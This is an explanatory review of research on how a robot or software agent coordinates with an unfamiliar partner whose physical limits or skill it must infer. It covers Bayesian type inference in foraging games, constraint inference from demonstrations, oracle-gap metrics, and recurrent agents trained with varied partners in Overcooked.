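# Coordinating with a partner whose physical limits are unknown

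## The problem of an unfamiliar partner with unknown limits

Coordinating with an unfamiliar partner is a research problem in artificial intelligence and robotics. An agent, a program or robot that chooses its own actions, has to pursue a shared goal with another agent or a person it does not control and has not trained with. The problem is harder when the partner has physical limits the agent has not been told about, such as a joint that turns slowly or an arm that cannot lift. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) observe in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* that research on unfamiliar partners usually assumes the agent already knows what its partner can do.

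Two robot arms are carrying a long beam, one at each end. The first joint of one arm, which swings the whole arm around its base, is worn and turns at a fraction of its normal speed. The other arm, the helper, has no record of the fault. If the helper plans a fast sweep to the left, its partner cannot keep up and the beam jams. A slower sweep would work, and a route that relies on the partner's healthy joints might too. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulate tasks of this kind in *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*.

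### Capability, goal, preference and convention

Suppose the helper has noticed only that the partner's end of the beam lags on left turns. The partner may have a different goal, such as reaching another doorway. It may share the helper's goal but prefer to move gently. It may be following a convention, a rule that works only because both sides keep to it, such as letting the arm on the left lead. Or the lag may come from a limit on the partner's capability, because its joint cannot turn any faster.

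Tisnikar and colleagues distinguish capabilities, which determine the behaviours a partner could produce, from preferences, which help to explain which of those it picks. Let *s* be the current state (where the arms and the beam are) and *c* the partner's capability. Together they determine the set *A(s, c)* of actions open to the partner. Goals and preferences rank the actions in this set, and conventions settle ties, but none of them can add an action to it. Because the set also depends on the state, an arm with a damaged joint may be able to move the beam a certain way from one posture but not from another.

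Tisnikar and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose human partner leaves it to carry a bulky object. If the partner chose to do something else, the robot can still count on them for the next heavy load. But if the partner cannot lift and the robot mistakes this for a choice, a plan that assigns them the load will fail. The opposite mistake is less serious, but a robot that treats every choice as an inability will do work that its partner could have shared.

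Capability is also worth separating from the rest because it lasts. The goal changes with every new task, and a convention that suits one task may make no sense in the next, but the slow joint stays slow whatever the arm is carrying. The helper can therefore use an estimate of capability on tasks it has never seen. People seem to track something similar. *Collaborative Decision Making Is Grounded in Representations of Other People's Competence*, a psychology paper, proposes that human collaboration rests on an intuitive grasp of what others can do as well as what they think.

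### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Three terms from machine learning come up throughout this research. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, strengthening behaviour that earns more reward. It produces a policy, a rule that uses what the agent has observed so far to assign a probability to each possible next action. A planner instead uses a model of the world to simulate possible sequences of actions and picks the one with the best predicted result.

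In ad hoc teamwork, an agent cooperates with teammates it does not control, without having trained or agreed on conventions with them. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues set this as a formal challenge in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010). They open with the example of a cyclist who falls in a park. Several strangers run to help, and none of them knows who has a phone, who has learned first aid or who can run fast. Stone and colleagues argue that a good team player must be adept at assessing what the others can do, especially in relation to its own abilities. For example, someone with first-aid training should examine the cyclist, unless one of the others is a doctor.

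They also specify a test in which the experimenter takes a team that can do the task, replaces a random member with the agent and records the team's score. The experimenter repeats this over many tasks and teams, then compares two agents by their total scores. A teammate qualifies for the test only if it belongs to at least one team that reaches a minimum expected score on every task. An arm with a slow joint qualifies if some teammate could carry the beam with it, but a partner that can contribute nothing is excluded.

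The field has included work on limited teammates from the start. Stone and colleagues describe an analysis by Stone and Kraus, also from 2010, in which a "teacher" and a "learner" take turns at a gambling machine with three levers. The learner can pull only the two levers with lower average payoffs, and does not know which of those is better. The teacher must decide whether to pull the best lever or a poorer one so that the learner can see what it pays. The teacher knows from the start which levers the learner can reach, so the analysis does not address the harder question of how it could have found out.

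By 2022 there was enough work for Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, to organise it. They name three assumptions: the agent has had no chance to coordinate beforehand, it cannot change how its teammates behave or learn, and everyone shares a common objective even if some have additional aims of their own. They then divide the agent's job into four subtasks:

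- representing knowledge about the environment and about possible teammates;
- modelling the current teammates;
- selecting actions in the light of that model;
- adapting when new information arrives.

As part of the first subtask, the healthy arm needs a way to represent that its partner's first joint is slow. A helper that can describe a partner only by a list of familiar strategies cannot represent this.

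Zero-shot coordination is coordination at the first attempt, with no practice together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) introduced a strict form of the problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Designers build their agents separately, and the agents play a game together once, knowing its rules but unable to agree on a strategy. The paper's example uses another set of levers. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score 1 point if they choose the same one. Nothing distinguishes the levers, so they can only guess, and their expected score is 0.1. If the prize on one lever is lowered to 0.9, guessing among the other nine gives an expected score of 1/9, or about 0.11, while two strangers who both choose the odd one out score 0.9.

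Agents that learn by self-play, practising with copies of themselves, miss this solution. They settle on one of the full-prize levers and score 1.0 in training. When Hu and colleagues paired agents that had trained separately, the agents failed to coordinate because each had formed its own arbitrary convention. Researchers now routinely measure this weakness. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which subtracts an agent's average score with separately trained partners from its average score with the partner it trained with. A large difference means that the agent relies on private conventions.

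In most of these tests, the unfamiliar partner comes from the same training program, started from different random numbers. Wolski and colleagues checked whether this is too easy by pairing agents from 11 different implementations of one method, and found almost the same average score across implementations (4.85) as within them (4.89). This is reassuring about conventions but has no bearing on physical limits, because in the strict form of the problem both agents know the whole game, including every move open to the other player. That assumption fails if the partner has a worn joint that nobody has mentioned.

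Authors disagree about how zero-shot coordination relates to ad hoc teamwork. Mirsky and colleagues treat zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents receive identical rewards. For Hu and colleagues, the difference is that an ad hoc teammate typically learns about the others, including their capabilities, while working with them, whereas a zero-shot agent in the pure case has a fixed policy and no time to revise it. They also assume that the partner was designed to work with strangers, but a person with a stiff shoulder may not have prepared for this.

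The term "zero-shot" has since been used more broadly. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, use it for new partners on new problems. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, also change both, and note that almost all of the more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, vary only the partner. Ye and colleagues use it for a helper that has watched its partner work with another robot, the demonstrator, and then takes the demonstrator's place on a different task.

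| Work | Partner | Task | What the agent has seen of this partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | New | The game it trained on | Nothing |
| Jha and colleagues | New | New | Nothing |
| Zhang and colleagues | New | New layout of a familiar game | Nothing |
| Ye and colleagues | Watched, never worked with | New, with obstacles in the way | Its work with another robot on other tasks |

Success in one row is weak evidence of success in another. In a foraging game that Zhang and colleagues used, agents that had trained with many partners on a single layout failed once the goals moved. The last row would not count as zero-shot under the 2020 definition, which gives the agent no record of its partner's behaviour. But that record matters a great deal when a physical limit is hidden, because a helper with no evidence about its partner can only prepare for limits in general.

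### What a partner did and what it could have done

A record of a partner's behaviour shows which actions it took, but not which others it could have taken. If the arm with the worn joint never swings fast to the left, it may be unable to, or the tasks so far may never have required it. Ye and colleagues make this the central difficulty of their study, and it affects any attempt to learn limits by observation.

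An observer learns something from an unused action only if using it would have been an improvement. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) turns this idea into a method. The observer knows what the task should minimize (path length, say) and assumes that the performer comes close to the minimum. If a better way exists that breaks no known rule, it must break an unknown one, or the performer would have taken it.

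The smallest example is a grid of 25 cells, some of them closed. Any cell could initially be open or closed, so there are 2²⁵ possible maps, about 34 million. Four demonstrated walks cross 17 of the cells, which proves that those cells are open. The other eight could each be open or closed, which leaves 2⁸ = 256 maps. Reasoning about the shorter walks that the walker did not take reduces the 256 to 3. In these three maps, only two cells remain in doubt, and at least one of them is closed. The method cannot narrow the maps further because no task offers a shorter path that passes through only one of the two cells.

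The same reasoning applies to closed cells in a place and a slow joint in a robot, and it has the same weaknesses in both cases. A straight walk gives no evidence about the cells beside it, because no alternative is shorter. Likewise, a beam-carrying task in which a fast left turn never helps gives no evidence about the first joint. The evidence is also weaker when the performer is imperfect. If a walk may be up to 20% longer than the best one, a 12-metre walk rules out only alternatives shorter than 10 metres.

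A less strict approach uses probabilities. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) look for the constraints that would make the observed behaviour most likely. An observer can also start with a prior, the probability it gives each possible limit before seeing any evidence. Combining the prior with the evidence gives the posterior, the probability of each limit afterwards.

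Suppose, for illustration, that a healthy arm has two equally good ways to move its end of the beam, one of which needs a fast turn of the first joint, and the partner uses the other way four times out of four. A healthy arm choosing at random would do this with probability (1/2)⁴, or 1/16, while an arm with a slow first joint would do it every time. If the helper's prior probability that the joint is slow is 10%, its posterior is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/16), or about 64%.

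If we also allow that the arm may be healthy but have a fixed habit of moving that way, and give this a prior of 20%, the posterior for a slow joint drops to 29% and the habit becomes the leading explanation at 58%. More demonstrations of the same kind will not help tell the two apart. Both explanations predict them with certainty, so the habit stays twice as probable as the fault however long the helper watches. A task on which the habitual way is blocked or much longer would help.

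The same ambiguity appears in the theory of learning from demonstrations. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. Methods for inferring constraints therefore generally assume that the rewards are known, and search for the smallest set of constraints that fits. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example of the reverse problem, in which a binding limit hides how strongly an agent prefers an action. The agent has two actions and may use the second at most three quarters of the time. If it uses the second exactly that often, an observer cannot tell whether it values that action a little more than the first or vastly more, because both would lead to the same behaviour.

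A helper therefore needs some information about its partner before it can infer the rest. Ye and colleagues, like Tisnikar and colleagues, tell their agents the goal of each task the agents observe. This simplification is reasonable for a carrying job in a warehouse but less safe in a home, where a person may have aims that the robot has not guessed.

A partner's limits are harder to detect when it carries an object with a companion, because the companion may compensate for them. For example, the companion may slow down or swing wider so that the beam arrives on time, and the result then doesn't reveal the partner's worn joint. Ye and colleagues argue that the companion's adjustments are also evidence, provided that the observer has a behavioural model, an assumption about how agents choose among the actions open to them. Without one, the observer can rule out only those limits that the partner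 has visibly exceeded.

### The oracle and the share of the gap closed

Experimenters often compare a helper with two other agents on the same tasks. The oracle receives information that the helper has to infer. Studies differ in what they give it; for Ye and colleagues it is the partner's true physical limits. The capability-blind planner learns nothing about those limits and plans from a fixed assumption, for instance that the partner can do everything a healthy robot can. Ye and colleagues run all three with the same planner and the same planning budget, so that only the information about the partner differs. Two quantities follow from the scores:

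oracle gap = oracle − helper

share of the gap closed = (helper − blind) / (oracle − blind)

Suppose the blind planner succeeds on 40% of tasks, the helper on 70% and the oracle on 80%. The oracle gap is the 10 percentage points the helper loses by having to infer the limits. The helper gains 30 of the 40 points between the blind planner and the oracle, so the share of the gap closed is 75%.

The share depends heavily on the blind planner. With the same helper and oracle, if the blind planner made a luckier assumption and succeeded on 60% of tasks, the share would fall to 10/20, or 50%. If its assumption made it fail every time, the share would rise to 70/80, or 87.5%. Real blind planners also vary widely. The one in Ye and colleagues' experiments succeeded between 0% and 51.9% of the time on new tasks, depending on the setting. Shares from different studies are therefore hard to compare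 unless each is reported with its three underlying scores.

The ratio can also mislead when its denominator is small. Research on language models uses the same ratio under the name "performance gap recovered", which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) credits to Burns and others. In that research, a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers, and the ceiling is a strong model that learned from correct answers. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a case with the weak model at 11.4%, the ceiling at 19.6% and the new model at 21.4%. The new model beat the ceiling by only 1.8 points, but the ratio is 122% because the ceiling was only 8.2 points above the weak model. If the blind planner and the oracle tie, the ratio is undefined. This happened on the easiest carrying task in Ye and colleagues' study, where both succeeded every time.

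Despite its name, an oracle that knows its partner's limits can still fail. It has to find a workable sequence of movements within its planning budget and predict which feasible action the partner will choose at each moment. Ye and colleagues' oracle succeeded on 96.3% of new tasks in their simplest setting and 70.4% in their hardest, so a helper that matched it in the hardest setting would still fail about three times in ten.

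## Estimating a teammate's skill level in a foraging game

Researchers were inferring how much a simulated forager could lift before anyone tried to infer the joint limits of a robot arm. Their work grew out of a method based on types, which are policies the teammate might be following. The helper starts with a list of types, checks which best predict the teammate's actions, and plans accordingly. Mirsky and colleagues describe Bayesian updating as the dominant way to infer the type, commonly starting with equal probabilities for all types.

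The early types had no setting for skill, so a helper needed a hundred copies of the same type to allow for a hundred skill levels, and had to run every copy after each observation. *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) gave each type adjustable parameters, which the helper estimates as it works. One of them is the teammate's lifting ability, so the method is an early form of capability inference. It represents that ability as a single number, whereas later work infers whole lists of household and kitchen abilities.

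### The rules of level-based foraging

The game takes place on a rectangular grid. Every agent and every item has a level between 0 and 1. On each turn an agent moves one cell or tries to load an item. A group collects an item if all its members stand next to it, they choose to load on the same turn, and

sum of the agents' levels ≥ the item's level.

The team earns 1 point per item. Albrecht and Stone set the skill levels so that no agent can lift every item alone but the whole team always can. The helper sees the whole grid, but its teammates see only a cone-shaped part of it. The helper has to estimate the radius and angle of that cone as well as the skill level.

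Suppose the helper has level 0.5 and is choosing between an item of level 0.9 that is three steps away and an item of level 0.7 that is eight steps away. A nearby teammate will follow the helper to either one, and a third agent is busy in a far corner. If the teammate's level is 0.45, the pair can lift 0.95 and should take the near item first. If it is 0.3, they can lift only 0.8 and should walk to the farther item, because their attempts to load the near one would fail until the third agent arrived.

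The helper only needs to know here whether the teammate's level is at least 0.4. If the true level is 0.45, an estimate of 0.6 does no harm, but an estimate of 0.39 leads the pair to the wrong item even though it is closer to the true level.

In a team of two, the rules guarantee that the players can lift every item together. The teammate's level still matters because it determines which items the teammate can collect alone, leaving the helper free to work elsewhere.

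### What a teammate's choices reveal about its level

Albrecht and Stone's helper considers four types:

- a distance leader, which heads for the farthest item it can see;
- a skill leader, which heads for the highest-level item below its own level, or for the highest-level item in view if none is below;
- a distance follower, which picks the farthest agent it can see and heads for the item that agent would choose as a distance leader;
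- a skill follower, which picks the visible agent with the highest level above its own (or the farthest, if none is above) and heads for the item that agent would choose as a skill leader.

A distance leader or distance follower walks to the same item whether its level is 0.1 or 0.9, so its route is no evidence of how much it can lift. A failed attempt to load would be evidence, because the helper knows its own level and the item's, but the helper's update uses only the probability of the teammate's chosen action and ignores whether the load succeeded. The helper can therefore learn about the level only from a teammate whose behavioural model takes its own level into account.

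After each action, the helper updates its belief in every type:

new belief in a type ∝ old belief × probability of the observed action under that type and its current parameter estimates.

It then rescales the beliefs so they add up to 1. Each type gives about 96% probability to its intended action and about 1% to each of the other four. Without that 1%, a bad early estimate of the level could permanently reduce the belief in the true type to zero.

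A skill leader with level 0.45 sees an item of level 0.4 nearby to the west and an item of level 0.2 farther to the east, and it steps west. The helper considers only two types, skill leader and distance leader, and starts with 50% belief in each. If it has estimated the skill leader's level correctly, it expects a skill leader to go west and a distance leader to go east, so its belief in the skill leader rises to 99%. If its estimate is 0.3, it expects both types to go east, because 0.2 is then the best item below the skill leader's estimated level. The step west then has a 1% probability under either type, so the belief stays at 50%. If the helper had also considered a third type that it expected to go west, nearly all its belief would have shifted to that type. The helper therefore has to estimate the type and the level together.

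The same step is also evidence about the teammate's skill level. A skill leader would go west if its level were above 0.4. It would also go west if its level were 0.2 or less, because neither item would then be below its level and it would head for the higher-level one. It would go east only at levels in between. Albrecht and Stone compare three ways to estimate the level from such evidence.

Approximate gradient ascent tries five evenly spaced values of a parameter, calculates how probable the latest action would be under each, and fits a curve (a polynomial of degree four) to the results. It then moves the current estimate in the direction that increases this probability on the curve. In the example, the curve has a minimum near 0.17, so an estimate that starts at 0.3 rises towards the true level, but one that starts at 0.1 falls to 0. The method also keeps nothing from earlier observations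 except the current estimate.

Approximate Bayesian updating fits the same kind of curve but keeps a probability distribution over the parameter's possible values. After each action, it multiplies the distribution by the curve, fits a new degree-four polynomial to the product and rescales it. The estimate is the average of ten random draws from the result. In the example, an exact calculation from a uniform prior would put about 75% of the probability on levels above 0.4 and 25% on levels of 0.2 or below. If the teammate later passed over an item of level 0.5 for one of level 0.4, with no others in view, only levels between 0.4 and 0.5 would be consistent with its choices.

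Exact global optimisation searches, without using the curve, for the combination of parameters that makes the whole history of actions most probable, measured as the product of the probabilities of all the actions so far. Checking each trial value takes a lot of computation, so the search uses earlier results to choose the next one and stops after ten trials. Unlike the other two methods, it considers the level, radius and angle jointly. This matters because a teammate that ignores an item may be too weak to choose it or may not have seen it.

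The helper must also decide which types' estimates to update after each action. It can update all four, or save time by updating only one. Albrecht and Stone tried choosing that type at random, with probabilities proportional to the helper's current beliefs. They also tried a bandit algorithm, which divides its attempts among options with unknown payoffs, and used the size of the change in the estimate as the payoff.

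### How much it helped to know the teammate's parameters

Albrecht and Stone tested each version on 500 random instances in each of two worlds. One was a 10×10 grid with 2 agents, 5 items and a limit of 100 steps, and the other was a 15×15 grid with 3 agents, 10 items and a limit of 150 steps. The helper planned by simulating hundreds of possible futures at every step, each time drawing the teammates' types from its current beliefs.

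They also ran two comparison agents that never updated their parameters. The better-informed one had the correct skill and sight parameters for the teammate's true type and random ones for the other three, so it still had to work out the type. It collected every item in 98% of the instances in the small world and 79% in the large one. The other agent had random parameters for all four types and did so in 71% and 41%, respectively.

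When the two agents did finish, their times differed by fewer than ten steps on average. Wrong parameters hurt performance by trapping the helper in a cycle of useless actions, because it kept predicting a teammate action that never happened. More time would hardly have helped.

Among the estimation methods, gradient ascent completed the fewest instances and global optimisation the most. With more trial values per update, global optimisation approached the agent with known parameters in both worlds, but took much longer. The methods also differed in how much belief the helper ended up placing on the true type in the small world, when it updated all four types at every step:

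| Parameters | Seconds per update of one type | Final belief in the true type |
|---|---|---|
| Random, never updated | – | 0.314 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.03 | 0.313 |
| Bayesian updating | 0.05 | 0.401 |
| Global optimisation, 10 trial values | about 1 | 0.482 |
| Global optimisation, 50 trial values | – | 0.574 |
| Correct for the true type | – | 0.975 |

These beliefs are low for a list of only four types. Even the best estimator closed about 39% of the gap between the belief reached with random parameters and the belief reached with correct ones. By the end of a run, the helper had on average placed more than 90% of its belief on a single type, so it was often confident in the wrong one.

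Bayesian updating estimated parameters with a much smaller average error than global optimisation, but agents using it completed fewer instances. Albrecht and Stone found that global optimisation more often produced the right combination of values, which in many cases was crucial for planning. The foraging example above is consistent with this, since a small error on the wrong side of a threshold does more harm than a large one on the right side.

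Updating one type per step worked about as well as updating all four and took roughly a quarter of the computing time. Choosing that type with the bandit algorithm generally worked better than choosing it by current belief, which tended to neglect types that had started badly.

Shafipour Yourdshahi, do Carmo Alves and colleagues (2022), in *On-line estimators for ad-hoc task execution*, built directly on this work. Their helper keeps 100 guesses at the parameters for each type and checks them whenever a teammate finishes an item. It discards guesses that keep predicting the wrong item and builds new ones, mostly from values that have predicted correctly. In games with 7 teammates on a 30×30 grid, its parameter errors were consistently lower than those of gradient ascent and Bayesian updating. But the team collected about as many items whichever method the helper used, with 20 to 80 items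 on the grid, evidently because the helper would have acted much the same without the better estimates. The method had a clear advantage only in larger teams, especially with 15 teammates.

### When the true type is missing

Albrecht and Stone assume that the teammate's true type is on the helper's list. If it isn't, Bayesian updating still produces probabilities that add up to 1, and may still settle on one type. In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) stress that these probabilities only rank the listed types against one another. A probability of 99% for one type means that the others predicted the teammate's behaviour less well, but that type may also be wrong.

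Albrecht and colleagues give a small example of how a helper can fail when its list of possible partner types is wrong. The helper must choose the same action as its partner once. The partner alternates left, right, left, right, but the only type on the helper's list alternates right, left, right, left. The helper therefore expects to match its partner on every turn but always chooses the opposite action, and never completes the task. Albrecht and colleagues call a list that can cause this kind of endless failure a critical type space, and Albrecht and Stone recognised the same problem in the endless cycles of their foraging game. Wrong types can also be harmless. If the list instead holds one type that always goes right and another that goes left, right, right, neither matches the partner, but both correctly predict its second move, so the helper completes the task on that turn.

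One remedy is to add a model to the list that learns the partner's behaviour from scratch. If this model is guaranteed to become accurate, the helper's beliefs gradually shift towards it and away from the wrong types. Another remedy is to test the type the helper considers most likely during the interaction. In *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019) have the helper draw an action that this type might have taken at each step, building an imaginary record alongside the real one. The helper scores how well each record fits the type and uses further imaginary records to learn how large a difference would arise by chance. If the real difference is too large, the helper rejects the type and can try others or fall back on a cautious plan. The test is passive, however, because the helper does not choose actions to provoke a revealing response.

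Shafipour Yourdshahi and colleagues also tested a foraging helper whose list of possible teammate types left out the true ones. The list had one type that heads for the farthest visible item and another that heads for the item with the highest sum of grid coordinates. The actual teammates went for the nearest item or the one with the lowest sum. In this test, the new method beat gradient ascent and Bayesian updating only when there were 80 items. A fourth method, which tracks types and parameters with a large set of random samples inside the planner, performed best. The researchers suspect that acting greedily can help when none of the available types is right.

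Researchers have also trained neural networks to infer teammates' types without a handwritten list of types. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) describes a network that needs no labels for the true types. It can generalise to unfamiliar teammates if the agent has previously worked with others that behaved similarly.

### Identifying teammates from partial observations

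The foraging helper saw the whole grid and every action its teammates took, which a robot usually can't do. Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues (2022), in *Assisting Unknown Teammates in Unknown Tasks*, removed both advantages. In one of their experiments, two predators had to surround a moving prey on a 5×5 grid. The helper controlled one predator, saw distant cells less reliably than near ones, and never observed its teammate's actions directly. The teammate was one of three types. The greedy type moved straight at the prey, ignoring obstacles, the teammate-aware type took the shortest path around obstacles, and the third tried to surround the prey, taking the helper's position into account.

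The helper had a model of the game for each of the three types of teammate, and a policy computed in advance for each model. After every observation it updated its belief in each model, then chose its next action by mixing the three policies in proportion to those beliefs. Ribeiro and colleagues ran 96 trials, 32 with each type, and found that this helper and a better-informed planner took almost the same number of steps.

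That planner, named Perseus after the algorithm that computed its policy, knew from the start which of the three types its teammate was, but had the same unreliable view of the grid as the helper. Comparing the two therefore isolates the performance lost by having to infer the type, and in this game that loss was close to zero. A third agent, which knew the type and saw the full state of the game, did best.

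A helper that has to infer its teammate's type may score nearly as well as a planner that knows the type, either because it infers well or because the type hardly matters. *Making Friends in the Dark* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2023) suggests that the second explanation accounts for much of the helper's success in a pursuit game with two teammate types. It compared the helper and the planner with an agent that picked one of the prepared policies at random on every step. The average reward was 86.97 for the planner, 86.41 for the helper and 81.34 for the random picker. The helper closed 90% of the gap between the random picker and the planner, but that gap was under six points and could be noise, given 32 trials per agent and large variation between trials. When the task was unknown instead, the random picker averaged only 47.59, against 82.59 for the helper and 88.03 for the planner.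 The teammate types in these games also differ only in strategy, since every predator can make the same moves, so the results are weak evidence about inferring physical limits.

The method also needs a table of every possible state. In the 2023 study, the largest game had 4,831 states, and computing one policy for it took almost 12 hours on average. *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) replaces the tables with a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. The helper first practises with each known team on each known task and records only its own actions and observations. The network is trained on these records to identify the team and task. During a new game, it produces a probability for each combination, and the helper mixes its trained policies according to these probabilities. The helper never sees the full state or its teammates' actions, even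 during training.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested RecBayes in foraging and predator–prey games with up to 970,200 states and compared it with oracles that knew the team and task. They scored each agent on a scale from 0, for acting at random, to 1, for an original member of the team, and counted anything above 0.90 as near optimal. One version of RecBayes was near optimal in 10 of 12 settings and the other in 11.

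Agents can score high on this scale even when they are much slower than the oracle, because random agents are far slower still. In 10×10 foraging with an unknown team, the second version took 25.88 steps on average to its oracle's 15.15, but it still scored 0.93 because random play took 230 steps. In the hardest case, a 10×10 predator–prey game with an unknown task, the first version took 78.65 steps to its oracle's 17.52 and scored 0.85.

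RecBayes brings type-based inference to much larger games, but it identifies only teams that the helper has practised with. Ribeiro and colleagues explicitly leave entirely new teams out of scope, and the teams they use again differ in strategy, not ability. A helper using RecBayes could recognise a partner with a worn joint only if it had practised with a team that had a similar fault. RecBayes has no equivalent of Albrecht and Stone's adjustable level, which lets a helper estimate a degree of skill it has never encountered.

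## Policies trained on many partners, without an explicit capability model

A helper that works from a list of types or teams depends on that list being right. To avoid needing a list, the designer can train a single policy with memory alongside many different partners and reward it only for completing the task. If a partner's weakness changes which action is best, training should teach the policy to detect signs of the weakness and respond to them. Estimating a weakness that doesn't change the best action wouldn't help, just as better estimates largely didn't help the smaller foraging teams studied by Shafipour Yourdshahi and colleagues.

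The approach also needs no hand-written behavioural model. Albrecht and Stone had to write one for each type, whereas a trained policy can exploit any regularities its training partners share. Those partners serve as a prior, so if none of them had a certain limit, training did not reward the policy for detecting it.

### Training against a population of partners

A common method is Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse and others introduced in 2021. The designer trains several agents by self-play, saves copies at intermediate stages to serve as less skilled partners, and trains the helper with the whole collection. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) describes a recent population of this kind, with 16 training partners that differ in style and skill and another 16 for testing. A half-trained agent plays badly but can still make every move in the game,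 so its weakness differs from a physical limit such as a worn joint. Some researchers in assistive robotics have instead trained helpers with simulated people who have physical impairments.

A fixed population can leave gaps. Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, generate new teammates throughout training and aim them at the helper's weak points. For a given teammate, they define

regret = return with that teammate's best possible partner − return with the helper.

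The regret is an oracle gap, the difference between the score a teammate would get with its ideal partner and the score it gets with the helper. A generator trains a teammate to make this regret large, the helper trains with all the teammates generated so far, and the cycle repeats. The helper was tested with unfamiliar teammates on a foraging game and five Overcooked kitchens. It had the highest average score in five of the six, ahead of Fictitious Co-Play and five other methods.

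Without a further constraint, the generator tends to produce teammates that ruin the task whenever they are paired with the helper. Wang and colleagues therefore also reward it for producing teammates with whom an ideal partner could still do well from any situation that comes up in training. A teammate with a slow joint could meet this standard. But they give the example of a robot chef in a narrow corridor that makes a safety stop for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. Once it has stopped, no partner can finish a dish, so the objective discourages generating such a chef, even though a real helper would benefit from learning about its limit.

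Varied training also cannot replace evidence about the current partner. Wang and colleagues describe a one-step task in which two agents each fetch one of two objects and succeed only if they pick different ones. One possible teammate always takes the first object, and another always takes the second. No single policy is optimal with both, because the helper has to choose before it has observed its teammate. To adapt, the helper needs time to observe its partner and a memory of what it observed.

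Tisnikar and colleagues object that population methods train the helper's policy without building an explicit model of the current partner's capabilities that the helper could reuse. A policy with memory might still form an implicit model, and researchers can look for one.

### What a recurrent agent stores about its partner's speed

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained helpers in Overcooked with partners of uneven ability. Each partner has separate pretrained networks for the two subtasks of making soup, which are putting ingredients in the pot and serving (fetching a bowl, filling it and delivering it). Two cooldowns, *v*₁ and *v*₂, set how many time steps pass between its actions on the first and second subtask. With a cooldown of 9, a partner can act only about 40 times in a 400-step episode.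 It still picks sensible moves, but less often, so a cooldown resembles a slow joint much more closely than a half-trained policy does.

During training, each cooldown was drawn independently from {1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 9}. The test values were drawn from {0, 2, 3, 8, 10}, where 0, 8 and 10 were new, and 0 and 10 lay outside the training range. The helper never received the cooldowns as input. It had an extra action that set which subtask its partner worked on, and it earned reward for delivering soup and, early in training, for useful steps as well.

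The helper's own cooldown was always 2. Mon-Williams and colleagues found that a faster helper learned to work the same way with every partner, while a slower one struggled to learn an effective policy at all. The experiment therefore applies to helpers that are good enough to contribute but not to manage alone.

The main helper is a recurrent network trained with the full range of partners. Across five small kitchens, it outperformed both a network without memory and a recurrent network trained with a single partner. It was also better at keeping each partner on the subtask that partner did faster. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained each agent five times per kitchen and kept the best run, so the scores are closer to the method's best performance than to its typical performance.

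Linear probes were used to test what the helper's memory contained. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that takes weighted sums of a network's internal values. Here it received the helper's 128 memory values, averaged over the episode so far, and predicted the partner's speed at one subtask. The data came from 46 partners, with 20 episodes per partner in each kitchen, 16 for training and four for testing. At the start of an episode, the probe did no better than one trained on random numbers, but its accuracy rose as the helper saw more of its partner. The same partners appear in the training and test data, however, so the result does not show that a probe could identify a speed it had never been trained on.

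The representation was much weaker in a helper that could not assign subtasks. This helper met the same range of partners, and the researchers switched the partner's subtask halfway through so that the helper could observe both speeds. Yet the partner's speeds were harder to infer from its memory than from that of the helper trained with only one partner. This is probably because training preserves information only if it leads to more soup. Remembering that a partner serves quickly is useful to a helper that can keep that partner serving, but a helper that cannot give orders would do much the same thing whether its partner served quickly or slowly.

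A helper that assigns subtasks may also keep a record of its assignments in memory, which could explain part of the difference. If it has left its partner on serving for most of the episode, a probe could predict from that record alone that the partner serves quickly.

Either way, the finding is a problem for anyone who wants to use an implicit model on a new task, because the helper's memory holds what was useful in the training task. If a partner's reach never mattered in training, training doesn't reward the helper for tracking it, even if the next task depends on it.

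Mon-Williams and colleagues then changed the partner in the middle of an episode. They trained another helper on 600-step episodes, half of which included one change of partner at a random point between 30% and 70% of the way through. In the test, they replaced a partner that was fast with ingredients and slow at serving with its opposite at step 300. Soup production recovered after the change in all three kitchens tested, and the helper moved from assigning mostly ingredients to assigning mostly serving. Its memory also came to resemble its memory in episodes spent entirely with the second kind of partner. A Bayesian helper that assumes a fixed partner would first need enough new evidence to outweigh 300 steps of evidence about the old one. However, the recurrent helper had trained on such changes, and its designers would have to include other kinds of change in training too.

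In the last experiment, the helper observed only its own position, orientation and whatever it was holding, so it could not see its partner. The partners worked only on ingredients and differed in how often they acted at random, not in their cooldowns. With six new partners in each of five kitchens, the recurrent helper trained on varied partners averaged 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for the one trained with a single partner and 1.08 for the network without memory.

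The informative gap is between 9.43 and 5.8. An agent that sees only its own square and remembers nothing cannot keep track of what it has put in the pot, so its low score may have little to do with its partner. The test partners were also extreme, with three acting at random at most 10% of the time and three at least 90% of the time, so the helper only had to tell good partners from nearly useless ones.

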